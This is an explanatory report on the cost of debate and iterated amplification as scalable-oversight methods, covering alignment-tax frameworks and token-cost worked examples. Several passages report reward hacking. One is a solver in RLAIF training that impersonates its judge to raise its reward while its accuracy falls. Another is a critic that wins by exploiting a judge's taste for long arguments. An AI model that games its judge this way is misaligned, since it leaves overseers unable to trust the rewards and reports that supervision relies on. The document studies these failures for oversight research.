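# The cost and competitiveness of AI debate and iterated amplification at high capability levels

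## How debate and amplification work, and where their costs arise

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods for training AI systems to do work that people can no longer check unaided. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, who decides which side is right, and the systems learn from the verdict. In iterated amplification, a person uses several copies of a model to answer harder questions than the model can answer alone, and the developer then trains the model to match those answers. Both proposals came out of OpenAI in 2018, debate in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) and amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). Both methods use extra AI labour and some human labour to get a judgment that people can trust. A developer can save that labour by skipping them,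 so the amount they require affects whether anyone will use them.

### Why checking gets harder

A developer usually builds a language model in two stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, some process scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each score is called a reward, and together the scores form the reward signal. If the scoring has a consistent error, such as favouring confident wrong answers, the model tends to learn to exploit that error instead of doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking.

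The source of the scores depends on the task. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can say whether a car is driving well. Christiano and colleagues worried about tasks they call "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or running the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks, or take in enough information to judge somebody else's attempt. Real-world results eventually show how good an attempt was, but anyone training a model to design transit systems would wait about ten years to see how each design turned out.

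People can often judge results they could not produce themselves. Few people could control a robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but anyone can recognise one. An answer may still contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, and Irving and colleagues imagine a model that could point it out. The alleged flaw may not be real, so somebody has to check the criticism, and then the criticism of the criticism. Debate continues this process until the dispute reaches something a person can settle.

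A checker can also fail because there is too much to check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the quantity of AI output threatens to overwhelm human review long before AI produces anything that experts cannot understand. In software, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code it was merging in May 2026, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep pace. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output. By April 2026 each developer was merging, on average, 2.09 times as many changes as before the order. Reviewers in this position lack time more than understanding, so a supervision scheme that takes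 up their time would help them little.

### One debate, from question to update

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran debate training at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. One model played both debaters, with a different prompt for each role, and a smaller, weaker model judged.

In each episode, one debater, the solver, reasons privately about a question and then writes out a solution with a final answer. The critic reads the question and the solution, but not the private reasoning, and writes a short argument that the answer is wrong. In the longer version of the protocol, the solver then writes a rebuttal. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides whether the final answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues ask for several independent verdicts on the same exchange and take the fraction *r* that favours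 the solver. The solver's reward is *r* and the critic's is 1 − *r*. The learning algorithm then updates the shared model from both roles, while the judge stays fixed, so the model becomes slightly more likely to write solutions that survive criticism and criticism that succeeds.

The critic is rewarded for persuading the judge, which is not quite the same as being right. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and won almost every time because the judge favoured wordy ones, so Kenton and colleagues had to cap the number of words.

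The original game was more symmetrical. Both debaters see the question, state an answer, and take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge then picks the winner. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for a destination is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows a single path through it, with each side choosing the branch it thinks most damaging to the other. Recursive versions of debate use the same idea to save human effort. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes debaters repeatedly narrowing the dispute to a smaller sub-problem, with people judging only the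 last one.

Irving and colleagues make this argument mathematically by replacing the human judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. If a single debater offers evidence *x* for a statement *q*, the judge can confirm any statement for which some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true. Adding an opponent who picks the best objection *y* makes the test stronger, because some *x* must now make *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) true for every *y*. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

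Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes lie below some huge number. Alice states the total and how many lie in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge does only a few additions and that one test. However, the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it puts no limit on how much they might need.

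Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as empirical, and it may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

### One round of amplification

Christiano and colleagues use the example of a person, *H*, comparing two designs for a city's public transit with help from copies of a model, *M*. *H* asks a copy of *M* a subquestion, perhaps which design would cost more to build. After seeing the answer, *H* asks another, perhaps which groups of passengers each design would serve badly. After a fixed number of subquestions, *H* weighs the subanswers and writes an overall answer. Weighing them involves value judgments, such as how much risk the city should accept, and this is how human preferences get into the training data.

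In the distillation step, the developer trains *M* on pairs of questions and combined answers to give in one step the answer that this slower procedure reached. The improved *M* then assists *H* in the next round, where *H* can handle somewhat harder questions because the subanswers are better. At the start, *M* answers at random, so *H* is in effect working alone.

Because *H*'s time is scarce, Christiano and colleagues train another model to imitate how *H* chooses subquestions and combines subanswers, and use that model to produce the training data. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, adds that *M* could sometimes replace *H*, most often when *M* is confident.

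*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by a similar cycle. Its network could suggest a good move without looking ahead. A search procedure used the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations, which found better moves but took far more computation. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices. The rules of Go determine who won, but amplification's standard for a good answer comes only from how *H* splits questions and combines the answers to the parts.

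Each round splits a question only once, but the subanswers come from a model that learned from earlier splits, so a deep decomposition tree builds up implicitly over many rounds. Hubinger describes the limit of this process, with infinite data and an infinitely large model, as a massive tree of people consulting one another. The main doubt about the method is whether real tasks break up this way. The 2018 experiments could not settle this because they used small algorithmic puzzles and a program in place of *H*. Christiano and colleagues set a low bar for decomposition, since *M* can still learn if ten copies working together do slightly better than one. That makes the method more likely to work but not cheaper, because the developer still pays for wasteful decompositions.

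Amplification also relies on someone thinking of the right subquestions. To find the best holiday destination, for example, it needs a tournament of comparisons between pairs of places, whereas in a debate the opponent only has to name a better place.

### Paying once, paying every time, and the cheaper alternatives

Training compute is used to produce a model, and inference compute is used to run it each time someone uses it. Ord likens the economics to those of software, which has a big upfront development cost and a comparatively low cost for each further customer. If training costs *T*, each use costs *c*, and people use the model *N* times, the average cost per use is *T*/*N* + *c*. Extra spending on training therefore adds less to the average as *N* grows, while an increase in *c* raises the average by the same amount at any *N*.

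Debate and amplification both aim to put their cost into training (*T*). Irving and colleagues note that a model trained by debate can then state its answer without debating. Distillation similarly lets a model trained by amplification answer without running the tree of copies. By contrast, *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes agents that learn to delegate parts of a task to further copies during use, so the cost of the tree recurs with each new task.

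In practice, training and inference costs overlap. When a developer runs a model to generate debates or subanswers for training, that inference is a training cost. Training may also continue after release. Buhl and colleagues want debate training to continue throughout deployment to keep the model honest as its work changes, and a developer who followed that plan would pay for debates as long as the model stayed in service.

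Measuring extra cost, or alignment tax, also requires a baseline, which for debate is usually reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In RLAIF, a model judges each answer, and its verdict supplies the reward. Kenton and colleagues implemented RLAIF as the debate training loop without the critic. The solver learned to manipulate the judge by inserting remarks that impersonated it, and the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. People can supply the scores instead, but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that human labels are expensive and that developers typically collect them before training, so the labels lag behind the model's current behavior.

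For some tasks a developer needs no judge, because an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known final answer or a run of a test suite, can provide a verifiable reward. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, call training on such rewards the method of choice for eliciting reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats these checks as a complement to human feedback, because they usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. An open-ended request may have many acceptable answers, each of which meets only part of what the user wanted (*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, 2026).

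Developers have stretched the approach with rubrics. A judge model marks each criterion *j* as met (*v*ⱼ = 1) or unmet (*v*ⱼ = 0). Every criterion has a weight *w*ⱼ, positive for merits and negative for faults, and the reward is

*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σ (positive *w*ⱼ).

Suppose two merits have weights of 5 and 3 and one fault has a weight of −4. A response with the heavier merit and the fault earns (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125. This method is RLAIF with a more detailed rubric, so the judge's mistakes still affect the reward. In tests on small models, though, Plesner and colleagues found that inexpensive judges often trained a model nearly as well as the best judge they tried. Using them makes the baseline cheaper, so debate's extra cost looks larger by comparison.

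Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a frontier lab using protocols in this family in production. Labs keep much of their training private, so undocumented use is possible. The public evidence on cost comes from theory and experiments.

### The four cost items

The extra labour falls under four heads, which the two schemes share unequally.

- The debaters' compute is a cost of debate. The model writes a critique, and perhaps a rebuttal, as well as an answer, with private reasoning behind each, and part of the training goes into making it a good critic when the developer mainly wanted a good solver.
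- Transcript length is mostly a cost of debate too. Each added turn is text that a debater must write and the judge must read. Amplification also leaves a record for *H* to read, but the fixed number of subquestions limits how long it gets.
- Human judging time is a cost of both. In debate, people give verdicts, or give enough of them to train a model that predicts the rest. In amplification, people choose subquestions and combine subanswers, at least until a model can imitate them.
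- The size of the decomposition tree is a cost of amplification. The number of subquestions multiplies with each level, and distillation spares the developer from running the whole tree only by adding a round of training for each step up in difficulty. Debate has a similar tree behind it but puts one path on the record. The debaters still need to know the tree well enough to pick that path, and the effort of knowing it goes into their compute.

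## What an alignment tax is and what it is measured against

A developer deciding whether to use debate or amplification needs to know how much more it costs than the alternative, a difference researchers call the alignment tax. The wiki entry *Alignment Tax* on LessWrong, a forum where researchers discuss AI safety, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, relative to building an unaligned one. The cost can be money, developer time, compute or lost performance. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the loss of all usefulness, where the only choice is between an unaligned system and none.

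Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original papers on both debate and amplification, used the term *alignment tax* in an August 2019 talk, the earliest use Wiktionary lists. He credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano distinguishes being willing to pay the tax from reducing it, for example by making existing algorithms easier to align.

### Three ways of dividing the cost

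Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, described three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022). A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, compute and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

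Leike gave rough numbers for two of these. He guessed that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. OpenAI took about nine months to complete the alignment training for GPT-3, but by late 2022 it could produce a fairly good model in three months by reusing data and code. Leike did not expect the saving to last, because people would struggle to evaluate the work of more capable models. Developers would then need AI-assisted evaluation, and the infrastructure for that was still under development. Debate is one form of AI-assisted evaluation, so the first developer to adopt it would probably be delayed by more than three months.

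Hubinger used two criteria to compare his 11 proposals. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Neither criterion is an amount, and the same tax can leave a method training-competitive for one team but not for another. A method that delays a team by three months is training-competitive if the team is a year ahead of its rivals, but not if it is two months ahead.

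*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates performance, cost and date. Cost covers both building and operating a system. A system is date-competitive if developers can create it sooner than its competitors, or not much later. Kokotajlo imagines a world in which the first AI project to reach some level of ability improves its system so fast that nobody can catch up. In that world, a project could build a system twice as capable at half the price and still lose because it took 100 days longer. Safe systems could lose in the same way. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, also by Kokotajlo, describes a period in which people can build powerful unsafe systems but nobody knows how to make a safe one. Someone then discovers a safe version that costs about the same. That version would be competitive on cost but not on date.

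The three schemes sort the same losses as follows.

| What the developer loses | Leike | Hubinger | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, compute and labour spent building the system | Development tax | Training competitiveness | Cost |
| Time before release | Time-to-deployment tax | Training competitiveness, if it uses up the lead | Date |
| Extra compute for each use | Performance tax, if it makes up for lost ability | No clear place | Cost |
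| Worse results on tasks | Performance tax | Performance competitiveness | Performance |

They differ most over the cost of running the finished system. In the comments under Kokotajlo's post, Hubinger suggested that training competitiveness roughly combines Kokotajlo's cost and date. Kokotajlo accepted this because he expected operating costs to matter much less than the cost of creating a system. Another commenter thought high running costs would be harder to sustain than high building costs, citing methods that rely on human feedback long after release. OpenAI's 2025 compute use gives this view some support, since it was split roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Kokotajlo was talking about which costs would decide who controls the future, so one company's compute budget does not refute him,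 but running costs are too large to ignore. They matter for debate in particular if developers continue debate training throughout deployment, as Buhl and colleagues recommend.

### Converting lost performance into compute

Christiano replied to Kokotajlo that he usually treats performance and cost as a single measure, because a developer can nearly always trade one for the other. A slightly weaker system can often match a stronger one if its owner spends more on running it, so he prefers to describe a system as "competitive with X% overhead". He thought this applied even to nuclear weapons, since one can ask how much more it would cost to cause the same destruction with conventional explosives.

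Leike's way of measuring the performance tax does this conversion explicitly. Suppose an unaligned model reaches performance *Z* on some capability and the aligned model falls short. If the aligned model needs *T*% more inference compute to get back to *Z*, the tax on that capability is *T*%. One way to spend the extra compute is best-of-*n* sampling, which means running the model *n* times on the same task and keeping the best answer. If a fraction *p* of tasks needs *n* runs and the rest need one, the average number of runs per task is (1 − *p*) + *pn*. The unaligned model needs one run per task, so

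tax = (1 − *p*) + *pn* − 1 = *p*(*n* − 1).

Best-of-2 on every task gives 1 × (2 − 1), a tax of 100%. Best-of-4 on 10% of tasks gives 0.1 × (4 − 1), or 30%. Leike's post gives 40% because, as a reader pointed out, he multiplied four runs by 10% without subtracting the one run that the unaligned model would also have used.

A very expensive safety measure can have a small average cost if it is rarely used. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (Gooen, 2026) proposes reserving costly, specialised agents for the small share of actions that could cause a catastrophe. Spending 100 times as much on 0.1% of actions adds 0.001 × 99, or about 10%, to the total cost. The developer also has to identify those actions. If a screening model checked every action at 5% of the action's own cost, the total increase would be about 15%, and any dangerous action it missed would get no extra protection.

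The formula assumes that every task takes the same resources to run and that picking the best answer takes none. Picking is often harder than generating the answers. A developer who uses a weak judge to choose among many answers may end up with the one that best fools the judge. In some cases the aligned model never produces an answer as good as the unaligned model's, however many answers it generates, and the tax is infinite.

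Christiano also limited his claim to small differences. He was comfortable comparing technologies in steps of 10%, but not compounding 70 such steps into a roughly thousandfold difference, because it is hard to imagine how to sensibly spend a thousand times more on an old technology. So a tax of 30% is meaningful, but a tax of 100,000% mostly shows that the aligned system cannot compete on that task.

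Kokotajlo objected that how much a gain in performance is worth, relative to a cut in price, depends on the kind of competition. He suggested that doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in a gradual economic contest, but to one hundredth in a struggle between a few powerful factions that rely on AI advisers. He therefore preferred to report both the extra compute and the change in capability. That seems right for debate and amplification, which use extra resources mainly in training and whose benefits, if any, appear in the quality of the finished model.

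### Hubinger's verdicts on amplification and debate

In 2020, Hubinger gave mostly conditional verdicts on amplification under both of his criteria. He thought training the basic form, where the model learns by imitation, would probably be competitive for highly cognitive work such as general-purpose decision-making, but not for fine motor control. That depends on whether imitation gives a rich enough signal for the model to learn efficiently from limited data. His versions of the method also include a check for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, and if models rarely passed it, that alone would make training uncompetitive.

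The performance of the finished system depends on what a large tree of people consulting one another could achieve. The system should be competitive if people can always break a hard task into easier parts, but if some tasks need flashes of insight that no such tree can reproduce, it would fail at the tasks where people most want advanced AI.

Hubinger also considered a variant in which the assisted person scores the model's answers and the model learns to earn high scores. Scoring an answer is usually easier than producing one, so this might train the model more efficiently and let it use ideas that no person would think of. The variant might also teach the model to offer convincing but bad ideas. If these ideas took a long time to fail, the method would look more competitive than it was.

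Hubinger noted that self-play had succeeded at Go, *Dota 2* and *StarCraft*, so debate might also be an efficient way to train models. But debate, unlike those games, needs a human judge, which greatly reduces the amount of training data a developer can collect, so each debate would have to teach the model much more. He suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and using its predictions as the reward, but warned that this could create its own safety and competitiveness problems. The experiment by Kenton and colleagues supports both the suggestion and the warning, since their AI judge removed the limit on data but the critic could exploit the judge.

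Hubinger assessed debate's performance competitiveness using a theorem about debates with cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of its opponent. Under this theorem, if there is no limit on the debaters' ability, a judge that runs in polynomial time can reach the right answer to every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The equivalent result for approval-based amplification covers only NP, where checking must take polynomial time. Hubinger doubted that the difference would matter in practice, since no real model is arbitrarily strong.

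In the same comment thread, Christiano said the goal for amplification was to be competitive on both cost and performance, "say to within overhead of 10%", though he said this might not be possible. He noted that the overhead is small if computing the reward takes little compute compared with training the model. Otherwise, a developer can limit the overhead by computing the reward for only a minority of attempts. If evaluating an attempt takes ten times as much compute as making it, evaluating one attempt in a hundred adds 10%. Kokotajlo then said that amplification seemed to have the best combination of the three kinds of competitiveness, and Christiano answered that the best existing implementation would be neither competitive nor safe at scale.

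### Choosing the baseline

All these measures compare an aligned system with something else, and researchers choose different things. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), the baseline is the pretrained model. With Φ standing for the score on a set of general benchmarks,

Δ = Φ(pretrained model) − Φ(model after safety training).

If safety training raises the score, Δ is negative. *SAVeR²* (2026) instead starts from a model that can already reason well, measures how much safety training reduces its reasoning performance, and sets the tax to zero if there is no drop, so the tax can never be negative.

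A baseline also has to isolate the effect of alignment. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers less helpfully in one language than in another. Safety training may have caused the gap, or the model may already have been weaker in that language, and only a comparison with the unaligned version of the same model can distinguish these causes.

The methods being compared must also reach a comparable level of safety. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measures the tax from a stated starting point to a fixed safety target, so that a method cannot look good by achieving less safety. It expresses the tax either as lost capability or as the amount of training compute equivalent to that loss. If RLAIF cannot reach the target that debate reaches, its lower tax is for a lower level of safety and is not comparable to debate's.

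In Kenton and colleagues' results on mathematics problems, the sign of debate's performance tax depends on the baseline. The solver reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with RLAIF and 77.3% with a verifiable reward. Debate's performance tax was therefore about negative two percentage points against RLAIF and about positive two and a half against the verifiable reward. Kenton and colleagues intend debate for tasks without known answers, where RLAIF is the more relevant baseline.

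Even with RLAIF as the baseline, the taxes can have opposite signs. Debate took longer to reach its peak, so it had a positive development tax and probably a time tax, but its performance tax was negative. A developer who stopped both runs early might well find RLAIF ahead, but with longer training the gap would widen in debate's favour, because the RLAIF model's accuracy fell after its peak while debate's held up. Without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so comparing the two peaks favours RLAIF. The most informative comparison would give each method the same compute and then test which model is better.

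### Spending more only on training

A method that triples the cost of training and adds nothing to the cost of each use has, in Leike's terms, a development tax of 200% and no performance tax. Hubinger would call its performance competitive, but whether he would call its training competitive depends on the developer's lead. The extra compute need not cause a delay if it can run in parallel, but if training takes three times as long, the method also does worse on Kokotajlo's date measure.

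The size of the tax depends on what has tripled and on what else the company pays for. The research group Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on inference. Tripling all of the training spending would add $8.2 billion to a compute bill of $6.8 billion, a tax of about 121%. But the $4.1 billion covers more than the runs that produced finished models. In a comparison of OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI found that final training runs used only a minority of R&D compute at all three. Debate or amplification would affect only part of those runs. If that part were, for illustration, 5% of the $4.1 billion, tripling it would add $0.41 billion, or about 6% of the compute bill.

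The size of the tax also depends on the denominator. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) defines the tax as the ratio of spending on safety to spending on capabilities. If the $4.1 billion is counted as capabilities spending, the same $0.41 billion is a 10% tax. That safety spending is a one-off training cost, so its share of the compute bill shrinks as use grows. If inference spending grew tenfold and training spending stayed the same, the share would fall from 6% to about 1.3%.

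### When the tax is negative

InstructGPT is the usual example of alignment work that made a model more useful. Leike reports that the first version did worse than GPT-3 on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, a positive performance tax that OpenAI mostly removed by mixing pretraining data into the later training. But most customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, because a pretrained model has not been trained to help its user. Human evaluators on average preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. The same training therefore produced a positive tax on some benchmarks and a large negative tax on usefulness. Canale cites an earlier finding that training on human feedback reduced the capabilities of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved those of models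 with 13 and 52 billion.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (AE Studio, 2024) argues that researchers should look for more methods like this. It argues that the leading labs all adopted training on human feedback probably because they could not compete without it, rather than out of concern about catastrophic risk. A method that developers need for commercial reasons does not depend on their willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

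Several readers objected to the label. One argued that training on human feedback teaches a model both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and that only the first makes it more capable. If raters rewarded only helpfulness, the reader argued, the model would lose no capability and might gain some, so the refusals still carry a positive tax. Leike had similarly noted that the preference for InstructGPT did not account for content restrictions that might block legitimate uses.

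Another reader argued that spending on alignment should be compared with the best other use of the money. If a lab could buy more capability by spending its budget elsewhere, alignment carries a positive tax even when it improves the model. AE Studio replied that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. That is possible, but showing it for a particular method would require comparing that method with other uses of the same budget, and the popularity of InstructGPT is not such a comparison. A third reader pointed out that alignment research could make AI more useful on average while a safe version of very advanced AI remained harder to build than a dangerous one.

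These objections matter for debate because almost any competent post-training looks like a negative tax when the baseline is a raw pretrained model. A debate-trained model would follow instructions better than that baseline, but so would a model trained by RLAIF, and only the difference between the two trained models should be credited to debate.

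## The compute cost of a single debate: debaters, rounds and transcripts

Comparing the cost of debate with that of RLAIF requires the prices of one debate and one ordinary judged answer. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a chunk of text that averages a little less than one English word. Input tokens, which a model reads, are cheaper than output tokens, which it writes. A debater's private reasoning counts as output.

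### Counting the tokens

Suppose the question is *Q* tokens long and the solver's answer is *A* tokens. After the answer come *k* speeches of *S* tokens each, such as a critique and a rebuttal. A debater reasons privately for *R* tokens before the answer and before each speech, then discards that reasoning. The debaters therefore write

*A* + *kS* + (*k* + 1)*R* tokens.

Each extra speech adds the same amount, *S* + *R*, so the text written grows in proportion to the number of speeches.

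Reading grows faster. Before each speech, a debater reads the question, the answer and every earlier speech. Adding these up, and including the solver's first look at the question, the debaters read

(*k* + 1)*Q* + *kA* + *Sk*(*k* − 1)/2 tokens.

The last term grows with the square of the number of speeches. A debate with 20 speeches involves 190 rereadings of an earlier speech, and one with 40 involves 780. The judge then reads the whole exchange and writes a verdict of *V* tokens. If it does this *J* times, it reads *J*(*Q* + *A* + *kS*) tokens and writes *JV*.

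Caching makes rereading cheaper because the provider stores its processing of a passage and charges much less when a later request opens with the same text. The amount of newly processed text then grows only in proportion to the number of speeches. Rereading still grows with the square of that number, but at the lower price. The opening text has to match exactly, so a developer should put the shared transcript first and each debater's instructions after it. A judge that runs on a different model can't reuse the debaters' stored processing.

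### A worked example

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists prices from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4, the debater, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, cost $0.15 and $0.60. Newer models have replaced both, so the totals below are out of date, but the proportions depend only on the ratios between prices. The debater's output costs five times as much as its input, and its tokens cost 20 to 25 times as much as the judge's.

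Assume a question of 300 tokens, an answer of 1,000, private reasoning of 4,000 tokens per turn and verdicts of 500 tokens. Speeches are 200 tokens, or about 150 words, the longest limit that Kenton and colleagues tried in their training experiment. The judge gives eight verdicts, as theirs did. With Claude Sonnet 4 as both debaters, GPT-4o-mini as judge and no caching, the costs in cents are:

| Exchange | Debaters' writing | Debaters' reading | Judge | Total | Multiple of answer alone |
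|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone, as in RLAIF | 7.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer and critique | 13.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 14.7 | 1.8 |
| Answer, critique and rebuttal | 20.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 21.5 | 2.7 |
| Answer and ten speeches | 70.5 | 6.7 | 0.6 | 77.8 | 9.7 |

Private reasoning accounts for most of this cost. In the exchange with one critique, it makes up 12 of the 14.7 cents. Cutting the critique from 150 words to 50 would save about 0.2 cents, so a word limit hardly affects the total. The judge accounts for about 3% of it.

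At these lengths the squared term adds little to the cost. Without caching, rereading earlier speeches would cost as much as writing new ones only after about 211 speeches, or 11 if the debaters did no private reasoning. When the answer being debated is long, caching matters even in a short debate. If the solver had written a program of 100,000 tokens, each new speech would cost 6.3 cents to write and another 30 cents for rereading the program. Assuming cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price, caching would reduce the 30 cents to 3.

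A debate between small models can cost less than one verdict from a large one. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested a setup in which a critic and a defender argued about whether a chatbot's response was unsafe, and a judge decided. All three roles ran on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, at a cost of 0.041 cents per case, compared with 0.090 cents for a single verdict from the larger GPT-4o. Agreement with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for the debate and 0.76 for GPT-4o. This saving is available when small models understand the case well enough to argue about it. It doesn't carry over to supervising a strong model, because the critic then has to be strong too.

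### What one critique buys

The evidence that a critic helps was mixed for several years. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, where a single AI tries to convince the judge. Debate had little or no advantage when the judge could see everything the debaters could, and Jiang and colleagues note that in some cases the judge did better by answering alone.

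In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic does help. A strong model proposed answers to 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In consultancy, the proposer then defended its answer. In debate, a critic built on the same model also reasoned about the answer, declared whether it agreed, and argued its position. A weaker model judged whether each answer was correct, and the researchers checked its verdicts against hidden tests or known solutions. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

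| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

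With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate. The last two results are statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the experiment could have missed gains as large as three to five points.

Using more compute did not by itself produce the same gain. On the code problems, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that wrote and defended its own answer. The judge's score did not change significantly for the larger Qwen pair and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

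In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's argument instead of testing it. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67–82% without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can test both conditions with little compute before running debates.

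People may use a critique better than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested both kinds of judge and accounted for their prior beliefs. If its result holds generally, experiments with weak AI judges understate how much the same transcript would help a person.

A stronger judge can make the critic largely unnecessary. When Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pair's transcripts to a judge as large as the debaters, its score rose from 0.69 to 0.81 with consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 with debate. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Which option is cheaper depends on how many verdicts the developer wants. In the worked example, an answer without a critic would cost 8.7 cents with one verdict from a judge priced like the debaters and 16.7 cents with eight, compared with 14.7 cents for a critique and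 a cheap judge. But debate is meant for developers who have no trusted judge as strong as the model they are supervising, so the strong judge may not be an option at high capability levels.

Readers of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, raised two objections. One was that a judge's macro-F1 can rise when it changes how often it says "correct", even if its verdicts are still random. If half the answers are right, a judge who guesses "correct" 90% of the time scores about 0.40, and one who guesses it half the time scores 0.50. This can't explain the whole gain, because in the three successful pairings the judge approved fewer wrong answers without rejecting noticeably more right ones. A judge that had only become more sceptical would have rejected more right answers too.

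The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the critic could agree with the proposer. One reader therefore called the protocol a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate. The results show what a critic contributes when it is trying to give its real opinion. A critic trained to win might use the same number of tokens to invent faults, which would give the judge less useful information for the same cost.

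### Whether rebuttals and longer debates pay

In the same experiment, almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judge reached the same verdict on 94–99% of answers in the successful pairings. In the worked example, stopping after the critique costs nearly a third less than an exchange with a rebuttal. However, Elasky and colleagues tested only the accuracy of verdicts on finished answers, and they leave open whether rebuttals help in training, where the answers change in response to the verdicts.

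Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment came closer to that question in 2026. They used best-of-*n* sampling as a low-compute stand-in for training, since choosing the answers that the judge scores highest favors the same kind of answers that training would reward. For each of 28 questions in coding, formal proof and visual logic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored every exchange. They then checked whether the answers that did best in the debate were correct.

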